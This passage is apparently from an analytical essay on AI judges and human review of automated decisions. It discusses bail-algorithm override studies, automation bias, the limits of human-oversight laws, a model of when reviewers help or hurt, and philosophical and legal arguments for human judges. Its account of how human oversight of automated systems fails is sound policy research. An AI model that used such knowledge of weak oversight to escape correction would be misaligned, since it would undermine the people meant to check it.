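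These are interim results from one county. Judges who see a score in half of their cases may learn to anticipate it in the other half, which would hide some of its effect. The score is also much cruder than the program that beat New York's judges in simulation. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it was harsher than the judges too. But Llama 3 received only the information used for the score, and newer models given the whole file might do much better.

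### The judges whose overrides help

Human review made bail decisions worse in a large city on the US East Coast. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared each judge with the city's algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, for example, they estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen which 80 percent to release. On average, the judges' overrides raised this misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

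The other 10 percent beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage probably came from information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, although that arrest gave them almost no information about the defendants they were judging.

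The two studies measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether judges improve on an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so a judge gets no credit for being more lenient than the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues count the formula's severity against it. In signal detection terms, the Wisconsin judges may have had a better threshold for cash bail than the formula without being any better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. If so, the county could have got much of the benefit of review by making the formula recommend cash bail less often.

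A court might want to let only the skilled judges override automated decisions. It would have to identify them by studying each judge's record, because they resembled their colleagues in age, politics and years on the bench, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The sample had only 62 judges, and about six of them were in the skilled group. Whoever decided which judges kept the power to override would also gain some control over the judges, which could threaten their independence.

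### Can reviewers prevent discrimination?

Overrides can introduce discrimination even when the reviewer means to correct the system. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges in Virginia who received a risk assessment when sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the study found judges more likely to depart from the assessment's advice toward a longer sentence when the offender was black. Departures related to age, employment and marriage tended to make sentences shorter. The racial pattern suggests bias but doesn't prove it, because judges may have known relevant facts missing from the records.

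In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether professionals would stop a system from discriminating. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to simulate work. To simulate repaying a loan, they also received money that tripled in value and chose how much to give back.

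The researchers then trained two kinds of AI system to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" system used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" system left out gender and nationality. 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Among the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. Those with the generic system knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

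The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Those who worked alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic system, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Their own stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. The generic system's bias therefore affected their choices, even though they often ignored its advice. When it rated one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time.

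The experiment shows less about reviewers whose job is to prevent discrimination. The participants earned more if they picked an applicant who did more sums or repaid more money, and most would have earned more by following either system. A participant who overrode the generic system to be fair to a woman would therefore usually have expected to lose money. Real lenders and employers face similar incentives, and in interviews afterwards participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. But a benefits agency could tell its reviewers to look for discrimination and pay them the same whatever they found.

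### Do people trust machines too much?

Good evidence from other fields supports the worry that referees will sign whatever the tool drafts. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a flight simulator study in which pilots had a checklist with an instruction to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Of the pilots with an automated checklist, 75 percent did so despite contradictory cockpit instruments, compared with 25 percent of those with a traditional checklist. Radiologists at every level of experience also read mammograms less accurately when an AI system gave them a wrong suggestion.

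Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, where people follow the machine without checking available evidence against it, from strong automation bias, where they see that evidence and follow the machine anyway. A referee who doesn't open the shift records shows the weak form. One who reads them, sees that the worker was on time and still signs a refusal for lateness shows the strong form. Neither label fits a referee whose agency allows no time to open the file.

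Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, and they report that the influence of Virginia's score declined over time. But recommendations do affect judges' decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common.

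Albright suggests that judges may expect less blame for releasing someone who later commits a crime if the algorithm recommended release. Elections may also affect how much judges worry about blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. These judges may have followed the advice more to avoid blame than because they trusted the algorithm. If so, training them to be more sceptical of it wouldn't help much.

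People can also trust machines too little. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Gaudeul and colleagues think this describes their participants better than automation bias does.

The override condition makes it easier to compare automation bias and aversion. Automation bias lowers h because the reviewer lets wrong decisions through, and aversion raises f because the reviewer rejects right ones. A reviewer who approves everything has an h and an f of zero, which leaves the system's accuracy unchanged. A reviewer with a strong aversion can make it much worse. When the system is very good, the reviewer who approves everything is therefore safer on accuracy alone.

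The findings about bail may not carry over to draft rulings. A risk score is a number that the judge can weigh against other things, whereas Nevada's tool gives the referee a finished decision with reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research showing that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of just helping with the analysis. Reasons can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice about antidepressants did the most noticeable harm when it came with a short, easily understood explanation, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, monitors how EU institutions handle personal data.)

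### Can a duty to review do harm?

A reviewer who approves every decision may change what people believe about a system without changing its accuracy. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills and official guidelines from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, which lets a government use an algorithm as long as a person takes part. Green argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies therefore give the public a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

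According to the EDPS, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the differences. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but their managers set targets for the number issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

Green wants governments to replace this kind of safeguard with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. For the Nevada tool, the agency would have to publish estimates of e, h and f, or at least of how many of the referees' overrides are right.

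Other researchers are more hopeful about individual reviewers. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues accept that it is ironic to have imperfect people oversee systems designed to outdo them, but point to cases where operators caught a system's errors. They set out four conditions for effective oversight, which the EDPS summarises. Reviewers must have a way to intervene in the system and the information they need to understand and evaluate its decisions. They must also be able in practice to override it when appropriate, and must intend to do the job properly, for example by trying to make the decisions fair.

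The EDPS also lists mistaken assumptions that lead organisations to neglect these conditions. One is that reviewers have the authority to decide. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked. Another is that reviewers can use their formal powers. Polish job centres let advisers override a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but the advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. A third is that reviewers will have the right intentions. In Robodebt, the employees could have stopped bad notices, but their targets rewarded speed.

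Like Green, the EDPS rejects the assumption that human review can make up for a defective system. They disagree mainly about what should happen when nobody knows whether the review works. Someone relying on the four conditions could approve a scheme because the referees have enough time, training and authority. Green would not let the agency start until it had evidence that the review works.

Green's demand seems right, because the four conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Most of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues had the power to override, more information than the algorithm and no manager telling them to hurry. Presumably they also wanted to decide well, but 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm. But Green goes too far in suggesting that people can't oversee algorithms reliably. The remaining 10 percent could, and the judges in Wisconsin were better than the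 formula at avoiding needless cash bail. A state may also have reasons for review besides accuracy, such as catching an official who tampers with the system, and those reasons still apply when h is low in ordinary cases.

The effect of human review is hard to measure when the automated system is very accurate. If the system errs in 1 percent of cases and reviewers correct 40 percent of those errors, review does more good than harm only if reviewers wrongly overturn fewer than about 4 in 1,000 correct decisions. A trial with a few hundred appeals couldn't reliably distinguish a reviewer who wrongly overturns 2 in 1,000 from one who wrongly overturns 8.

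### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

An agency can make the override condition easier to meet by choosing which decisions people review. Suppose the earlier system, which makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 appeals, can flag the 100 appeals where its confidence is lowest, and these contain 30 of the mistakes. Among those 100, e is 30 percent instead of 5, so h needs to be only about 2.3 times f. The reviewer with an h of 40 percent and an f of 3 percent corrects 12 decisions and spoils 2.1, leaving about 40 mistakes overall, compared with 58.5 when the same reviewer checked all 1,000 appeals.

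Doubtful cases are probably harder for people too, so f may be higher than 3 percent. But if h is 40 percent, reviewing the marked appeals would reduce mistakes as long as f stayed below about 17 percent. The referees would also have ten times as much time for each file.

This arrangement depends on the system flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong. The EDPS recommends, for example, that a benefits system hand over cases with conflicting income records, but warns that many systems can't reliably detect their own limits. A forged warning letter might lead the system to give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the example above, nobody checks 900 of the appeals, and the system gets 20 of those wrong. The worker who lost may know that the letter is a forgery, so a right to ask for review would bring some of those mistakes to a referee. To estimate how many high-confidence mistakes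 the system makes, the agency could also have referees decide a random sample of the 900 without seeing the system's answers, then investigate every disagreement.

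## What can a human judge give besides accuracy and independence?

Suppose Nevada had an AI judge that decided benefit appeals as accurately as the best referee, and that no official, supplier or party could influence it. A worker who lost before this judge couldn't object that the ruling was probably wrong or that the agency controlled it. Some philosophers and lawyers would still want a person to decide, for reasons that don't depend on how well the machine performs. We can test whether fair adjudication requires a human judge by asking whether a losing party who didn't get one could call the decision unfair. If not, a human judge may still be worth having as a further benefit.

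### Deciding for the right reasons

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines two judges. A Martian knows the position of every particle in the universe and uses the laws of physics to work out exactly what ruling a human judge would have printed. A "syntax monster" does the same using statistical patterns in earlier texts. Both produce the human judge's ruling word for word, ordering Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. But if Tom asks why he has to pay, the Martian can only talk about particles and the monster about patterns of letters, so neither offers him a reason why he ought to pay.

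Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that an AI judge can't give a valid legal decision because AI systems, however accurate, base their decisions on correlations. On this argument, judges in any desirable legal system must base their decisions on a normative rationale, meaning reasons of a kind that could justify the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi doesn't object to using the syntax monster for other jobs. It could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because economists also rely on correlations.

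Volokh rejects the first premise. He asks only that an AI judge give persuasive reasons for its decision, and deliberately doesn't ask it to explain how it decided. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that many cases have no single right answer in advance, so the result is right partly because an acceptable process produced it. This reply seems correct. A referee who dislikes Tom might decide against him for that reason, then find a respectable argument for the ruling because the case could have gone either way. An honest referee might have ruled the same way, but Tom could still call the decision unfair. Deciding for relevant reasons is therefore plausibly a necessary condition for fair adjudication.

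The second premise is weaker. Ebrahimi Afrouzi describes AI as predicting what a person would decide, like a content filter that predicts which posts a human moderator would flag. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers to hard problems, even if no one has answered them before. He could say that this training also only adjusts correlations, but his standard for human judges is low. They meet it even if they apply a rule mechanically, because "there is a rule that we should do so" is the right kind of reason. GPT-5 seems to do at least that, since its rulings in the accident case changed correctly when the court's rule did.

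Ebrahimi Afrouzi would answer that the correlations, rather than the rule, were the real basis for those rulings. Human reasoning also depends on brain cells, which don't follow legal rules, but he thinks brain cells correspond to a computer's circuits and human thought corresponds to the statistical process. But he doesn't show that the statistical process is the highest level at which we can describe a model. Rule-following might describe it at a higher level. He also allows that machines might understand what they write, and he doesn't deny that they can engage in moral reasoning. It is hard to see why a system that could do both couldn't decide a case because a rule required it.

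The law professor Frank Pasquale shares this doubt. Lat reports in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* that Pasquale told an audience that AI tools don't reason, but produce work that resembles the result of reasoning. Both a model's and a judge's written reasons may leave out what decided the case. In the war-crimes experiment, the gap between the two defendants suggests that at least 37 in 100 judges would have ruled differently for the other defendant, though none of them mentioned sympathy.

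Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that this kind of objection proves too much. If human judges don't decide for reasons either, that discredits human courts but doesn't justify AI ones. He would be right if no judge ever decided for the stated reasons. But the experiment suggests that judges only sometimes do, so it is useful to compare how often human and AI judges do.

He takes juries more seriously as an example, because a jury gives no reasons and its members may have voted as they did for different reasons. He sketches one possible answer, that juries decide questions of fact and only questions of law need a normative rationale. He accepts that an AI could then serve as a juror. By the same reasoning, an AI could settle whether the Nevada employer ever gave a warning, and only applying the statute would require a referee.

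### Being heard and answered

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that people take part differently in each way of settling social questions. They vote in elections, negotiate contracts, and, in adjudication, present proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. "Whatever destroys the meaning of that participation destroys the integrity of adjudication itself", he wrote in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) quotes this passage and adds that if machines can't respond to reasons, automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms. It also cites Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, who thinks that hearings show respect by treating people as having their own view of how the law applies to them.

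In the notation used earlier, independence requires that the decision d(m, w) not depend on w, the outsider's wishes. Fuller's condition, participation, requires that the decision can change when a party adds something relevant to m, the law and evidence. A hearing is a sham if the judge would refuse a worker's appeal whatever the worker showed, even that the warning letter carries a date on which the office was closed.

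An AI judge can meet this condition, and a human referee can fail it, for example by signing a draft without reading the worker's reply. A tester can check the AI judge by adding the evidence about the date to the file and running the appeal again. Some opportunity to be heard is very plausibly necessary for a fair decision, because a worker who never got to dispute the letter could complain even if it was genuine. This supports hearings, but it supports human judges only if a machine can't take in what the parties say.

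The parties may also want someone to answer them. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2023) thinks that people who discuss AI judges focus too much on output, such as whether decisions match the law, and too little on explainability, answerability and reciprocity. He doesn't think these values settle the matter by themselves. He is writing mainly about appeal judges, who must explain the law as well as apply it.

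An AI judge could explain its rulings without being answerable for them. It could spend hours answering a worker's questions about the ruling, in Spanish if necessary, which no referee has time to do. But it wouldn't have a job or a reputation to lose if its answers were bad. The head of the agency could answer for it instead, and order a new hearing when its explanation was unsound. The worker has a fair complaint if nobody has to do this. It is less clear that the answerable person must also be the judge, since governments already answer for courts' mistakes in cases that no minister has heard.

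Harry Meliniotis, who runs a dispute-resolution company, thinks the judge does have to be a person. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026), he considers construction firms that agree in advance to let a fully autonomous AI system resolve their dispute. He argues that adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgement, so the firms' consent doesn't turn the system's output into adjudication. Even if he is right about the word "adjudication", neither firm could easily call the result unfair, because both agreed to the procedure. If they had agreed to toss a coin, the loser couldn't have complained about the lack of a hearing. This reasoning doesn't apply to a worker who has to use the state's AI judge, because the worker hasn't agreed to it.

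### Do people think AI judges are less fair?

Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, summarises decades of psychological research on what makes people accept a procedure as fair. The research began with laboratory studies by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, in which participants considered a result fairer when the parties had more control over the evidence and arguments, regardless of who won. Tom Tyler later identified four things people look for: a chance to speak, an authority they trust to try to be fair, treatment as a full member of society, and neutrality. Peluso Lopes argues that AI judging can damage perceptions of fairness in ways that human judging doesn't.

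Chen and colleagues tested whether people see AI judges as less fair. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, chosen to resemble the US population. Each read one story about a man called John, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a marijuana charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John always lost. The stories also varied at random in whether the judge was a person or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the judge weighed each factor. Every story described the judge as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

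The researchers repeated the experiment in March 2021 with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The table shows how much each change moved the average rating.

| Change to the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human judge | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Reasoning that people can follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

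In the second experiment, a hearing and understandable reasoning together raised fairness ratings by 0.582 points, almost exactly as much as having an algorithm as the judge lowered them. People would therefore rate an AI judge with both about as fair as a human judge with neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could matter where human judges now decide from written submissions alone. But it doesn't close the gap with a human judge who offers both, because they raised the ratings of human judges too. The estimated gap was larger with a hearing (0.65 points) than without one (0.52), though that difference could be due to chance.

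Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap came from different beliefs about the judge. Beliefs about accuracy explained 29.3 percent, and beliefs about whether the judge considered all the facts explained 27.3 percent. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective explained 12 percent, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to speak explained only 2 percent. So people may object to an AI judge more because they expect it to do a worse job than because it can't listen. These estimates suggest that the gap would shrink from 0.59 points to about 0.42 if everyone believed the AI was as accurate as a human judge.

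Those percentages are less certain than the ratings. The researchers assigned the judges at random but couldn't assign beliefs at random, so they had to assume that no unmeasured trait affected both a person's beliefs and their rating. The answers also date from before most people had used a chatbot that could discuss the law. Beliefs about accuracy seem to explain part of the gap, so the gap may have changed since then.

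Even a large gap wouldn't show that AI judges are less fair. If people in some country rated the same trial half a point lower when the judge was a woman, that would be evidence of the raters' prejudice, not that women make worse judges. People can also believe an unfair trial was fair. A citizen who wins before Judge C without knowing that the ministry could have reversed the ruling will probably leave the court satisfied.

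Research on having a chance to speak shows the difference most clearly. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which people considered a procedure fairer because they could speak, even when their views had little influence on the decision. A court could therefore improve its fairness ratings by adding a hearing that rarely changed a ruling, as long as the parties felt the judge was listening. By Fuller's standard, such a hearing would make their participation meaningless.

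Perceptions still matter for other reasons. People obey the law partly because they think it treats them fairly, so distrust of AI judges could make them less likely to obey it. The UN Human Rights Committee also requires that a tribunal appear impartial to a reasonable observer. But a reasonable observer would know the relevant facts about the judge, which the average survey respondent may not.

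### A judge who could have been the defendant

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves, so that judge and defendant could in principle change places. This defence of human judges does not depend on their deciding better than machines. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I", and the verdict is then a form of self-government among equals. Nobody can put a machine on trial or send it to prison, so Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that the legal system will be ready for machine judges when machines can also be defendants.

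Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in another way. For example, judges who were exempt from the criminal law might impose cruel sentences because they would never have to serve one. An AI judge would not benefit from such an exemption. The people who write the law and the system's instructions could still be careless with other people's liberty, but an AI court could try them and send them to prison like anyone else.

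Sparks and Jayaram (2022) go further in *Rule by Automation*, arguing that automation makes people freer and more equal. They hold that a free and equal society has no human domination or hierarchy, and that automating government decisions leaves officials with less discretion over others. Their argument is much stronger for the AI judge supposed here, whose rulings nobody controls, than for one that a ministry or a company can alter.

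Human judges don't always meet the standard of role-reversibility. A citizen who decides asylum claims can't be deported from her own country, and a judge with life tenure is unlikely to need unemployment benefit. If fair judgement required a real possibility of changing places, every asylum ruling by a citizen would be unfair, which is hard to believe. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that the judge might have been born in the applicant's country. But in that sense nearly everyone could have been in nearly anyone's position, so what matters would be whether the judge can imagine being in the applicant's. Role-reversibility is probably better understood as one way of encouraging judges to imagine this than as a necessary condition of fairness.

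### The moral weight of a sentence

A judge who can imagine the defendant's position may also feel what it means to send that person to prison. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Susienka argues that people facing life-changing decisions deserve a decision-maker who feels this, even if an AI would reach the same conclusion. She relies on recognition respect, a concept the philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced in 1977 for the respect everyone is owed simply as a person. Judges have particular duties to the defendants in front of them, and to fulfil them, a judge must take responsibility for the sentence, knowing what it will do to the defendant's life.

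Susienka thinks that AI can't do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share our vulnerability. She also thinks that adding a human signature isn't enough, because the signer is unlikely to overrule the system often and may become what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they only partly control.

Human judges, however, don't always give defendants this kind of recognition. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral…*, the philosopher van Grunsven points out that people find some lives harder to see as fully expressive and responsive than others. For example, non-autistic people often misread autistic people, so an autistic defendant may get less recognition from a human judge than other defendants do. Susienka could reply that such a judge is failing in a duty that a machine can't have.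 That is a good reply to someone who thinks recognition has no value, but it doesn't get the defendant more recognition.

Suppose two judges each sentence a robber to eight years for similar crimes. Both judges listen carefully, follow the law and explain their reasons, but one lies awake that night and the other sleeps soundly. The second robber's sentence is no less fair, and he may not even know how the judge slept. Susienka would still find the second judge's calm troubling, and perhaps it is. Bearing the moral weight of a decision seems to be part of treating someone with full respect, as Susienka claims, but a decision can be fair without it.

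She also concedes that she wouldn't stop people from choosing an AI judge, and mentions those who have suffered biased treatment in a country that applies its laws unequally. They would be choosing the AI to get a fairer decision, which would make no sense if a decision could be fair only when a person bore its weight.

Susienka's other argument is about the people who stop judging. She follows the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy needs citizens with a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh mandatory sentence has to face what the law does, and may say publicly that it should change. If a machine imposes all such sentences correctly, a bad law may last longer because nobody has to apply it in person. This is a good reason to keep people involved in the most serious punishments. But their involvement would mainly benefit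 future defendants and the public, so leaving them out doesn't make today's sentence unfair.

### Mercy

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that judges who could have been the defendant are more willing to show mercy. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. In a later lecture, summarised in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez distinguished justice, which concerns what people deserve, from mercy, which is by definition undeserved and which legal rules can't fully explain.

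If that definition is right, mercy can't be a necessary condition of fair adjudication. A defendant who gets exactly the sentence he deserves has received justice and isn't owed a lighter one. Many things that people call mercy are really justice. If a judge reduces a sentence because the defendant stole to feed a child, she judges that he deserves less punishment than other thieves. Anyone else who stole for that reason then has an equal claim to a reduction, and an AI judge could take that reason into account.

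Mercy in the strict sense is the leniency a judge may give after counting every such reason. It raises a problem of fairness between defendants. Suppose two burglars deserve two years each, and the judge frees one of them out of mercy. If she had a relevant reason that applied to both, she should have freed the second burglar too. If she had no relevant reason, he may fairly ask why his liberty depended on her feelings, as the unsympathetic general could in the war-crimes appeal. A private person may forgive one debtor and not another, but a judge acts for a state that owes its citizens equal treatment.

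In disputes between private parties, mercy to one would also take something from the other. A judge who excuses a poor tenant from rent she owes gives away the landlord's money. Mercy therefore belongs mainly in criminal punishment, where the state can give up something of its own.

Mercy doesn't have to come from the judge. Many countries let a president, governor or monarch pardon offenders after the courts have finished. A state could have an AI judge impose the deserved sentence and leave a person free to reduce it. If Henderson and Brennan-Marquez are right that no machine can be merciful, this arrangement would preserve mercy without a human judge. It would probably preserve less of it, because a governor sees only the files that somebody sends instead of meeting every defendant as a trial judge does.

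The legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI adjudication to gradually shift legal values from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgement, towards "codified justice", which favours standardised rules. People who grew up with AI courts might come to see a pardon as an error in the system, and governors might then grant very few.

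## On what grounds do laws and courts reserve judging to humans?

The law might forbid a state to appoint an AI judge, even if the state left mercy to its governor. How long such a law should last depends on the reason for it. If the reason is that machines make too many mistakes, the law is no longer needed once they make fewer than people do, but greater accuracy is no reason to repeal a law meant to protect the dignity of the parties.

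Some rules require a judge to be a person. Others only forbid judges to delegate their decisions, whether to a clerk or a computer, so they don't rule out a machine that a state has openly appointed as a judge. Courts have relied mostly on the rules against delegation, even when they discuss machines.

### From an independent tribunal to a human judge

In her July 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, Satterthwaite derives a right to a human judge from the existing right to an independent and impartial tribunal. A special rapporteur's opinion doesn't bind states, but if she were correct, no state could abolish human judges to save money or clear a backlog, because the UN Human Rights Committee allows no exceptions to the right to such a tribunal.

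Satterthwaite states this conclusion right after giving the usual legal definitions of independence and impartiality. Her argument also assumes that only a person can meet these definitions, which she doesn't defend directly. But Górski thinks an AI court could be independent.

Her best evidence for the premise concerns who controls the machines. Courts in China use AI tools to monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which encourages judges to agree with the software. Like Sharp, she also worries about courts that depend on private suppliers' secret systems. These are good reasons to object to any judge that a ministry or a company controls, but the Chinese example shows that such a judge could be a person. Suppose a country had a human judge who obeyed the ministry and an AI judge that nobody could influence. A right to a human judge would favour the obedient one, even though the AI judge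 would better satisfy the right to an independent tribunal.

Satterthwaite could reply that no existing AI system is independent enough, and that a flat ban is easier to enforce than a requirement to inspect every system. This defence is reasonable and resembles the one for the ban on interested judges in *Tumey*. But it supports the ban only until somebody builds a system that passes inspection.

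The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never make final decisions. Some said that certain cases, such as family disputes, need sensitivity and human understanding. Others said that only a human verdict can guarantee a criminal defendant's dignity, or that AI can't reason and so can't give reasoned decisions. These reasons have little to do with independence. She also quotes Pakistan's Supreme Court, which in 2025 traced the legitimacy of justice to "the belief that a fellow human has truly listened".

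The point about family disputes partly concerns accuracy, since a judge who misunderstands a child's situation will probably make the wrong order. The other reasons fit better under the right to a fair hearing, which is in the same article of the treaty. Placing them there would probably weaken the right to a human judge, because parties often give up parts of a hearing, for example by agreeing to a decision based on written submissions.

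It is also unclear how much "access" requires. The Human Rights Committee insists on a proper tribunal for at least one stage, so a state might let an AI system decide first and have a human judge hear appeals. But Satterthwaite is wary of automating minor cases. She argues that people who bring small claims may depend heavily on the money and should not be required to give up human adjudication, though this leaves room for them to do so by choice.

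### The "myth of verification"

Even when a court has a human judge, it can be unclear who made the decision. Satterthwaite says it is extremely difficult to distinguish tools that only assist judges from tools that interfere in decisions. A summary that plays down some of the evidence may lead the judge to disregard that evidence, and a tool that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning.

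Satterthwaite calls the usual answer, that the judge will check the tool's work, "the myth of verification". A judge can't easily look inside a system to see whether flawed or discriminatory data affected its output, and checking by repeating all the work saves no time.

Her point about time is too strong for some tasks, because checking work can be much quicker than doing it. A referee can confirm in a minute that a statute exists and says what the draft claims, even if finding the statute would have taken an hour. Omissions are harder to check. If a tool reduces a 300-page file to five pages, the referee can compare every sentence of the summary with the file and still miss that page 212 shows the worker was in hospital. Someone has to read all 300 pages to find that. Nevada's tool made both kinds of error in testing.

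Satterthwaite concludes that keeping a human in the loop often won't ensure that the judge decides independently. Her appeal to independence is more convincing here than in her argument for a human judge. Whoever designs a summary for the judge partly controls what the judge sees, so the judge may decide honestly on merits that somebody else selected.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Similar systems used in arbitration and other alternatives to court are also high-risk. The act's preamble justifies this classification by citing the risk of bias, errors and opacity, so accuracy is a large part of the stated ground. The preamble adds that AI may support judges' decision-making power or independence but should not replace it, and that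 people must make the final decision.

The binding articles are less strict than the preamble. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. A system whose rulings stood unless a person stopped them could arguably comply, although it would be an AI judge by the do-nothing test. The preamble supports the opposite reading, but courts use a preamble to interpret the articles, and it can't create a duty by itself.

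Courts don't have to comply with these duties until 2 December 2027, the new date for this category according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The original date was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July 2026.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies, and the July amendments did not change it. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the lecture *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales, says that this "seemingly prevents" automated decisions about legal rights. Vos is right to qualify the claim, because a law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and people can explicitly consent to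 them. Those who consent can still ask for a person to intervene and contest the result. The article protects only human beings, so companies can't rely on it.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A draft ruling that a referee nearly always signs might count as an automated decision for the same reason. The GDPR's preamble mentions errors and discrimination, but the rights to human intervention and to contest the result also give people someone who must answer them.

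### Judges suspected of letting AI decide

In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judgment confirming that a health insurer must waive fees for an autistic child's treatment. The judge had included ChatGPT's answers to legal questions in the judgment. The court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting ChatGPT. If the chatbot had taken the judge's place, the parties would have lost their right to the judge whom the law assigned to them. This ground doesn't depend on the chatbot's accuracy, and it would apply equally if the judge had let an unauthorized person decide.

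A South African judge went further, in a case where nobody proved that AI had played any part. The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) concerned a divorced father who wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge refused, and then ordered that the children stay at the school while the father appealed. The father's lawyers found 11 faulty citations and quotations in the later judgment, which cited one non-existent case five times. Two of the three appeal judges thought the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote that if a machine had been "the true decision maker", the acting judge would have broken the oath of office and the father would have lost his constitutional right to have a court decide.

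Opperman's reasons are mostly about responsibility. A judgment must reflect the judge's considered view, and judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent. Another of Opperman's reasons is that other people must be able to find and check the law a judgment relies on. This reason has more to do with accuracy, and it applies to invented cases whether a person or a machine invents them. The judge's oath supports only a rule against judges handing over their decisions, since a machine that held the office itself would not be breaking anyone's oath.

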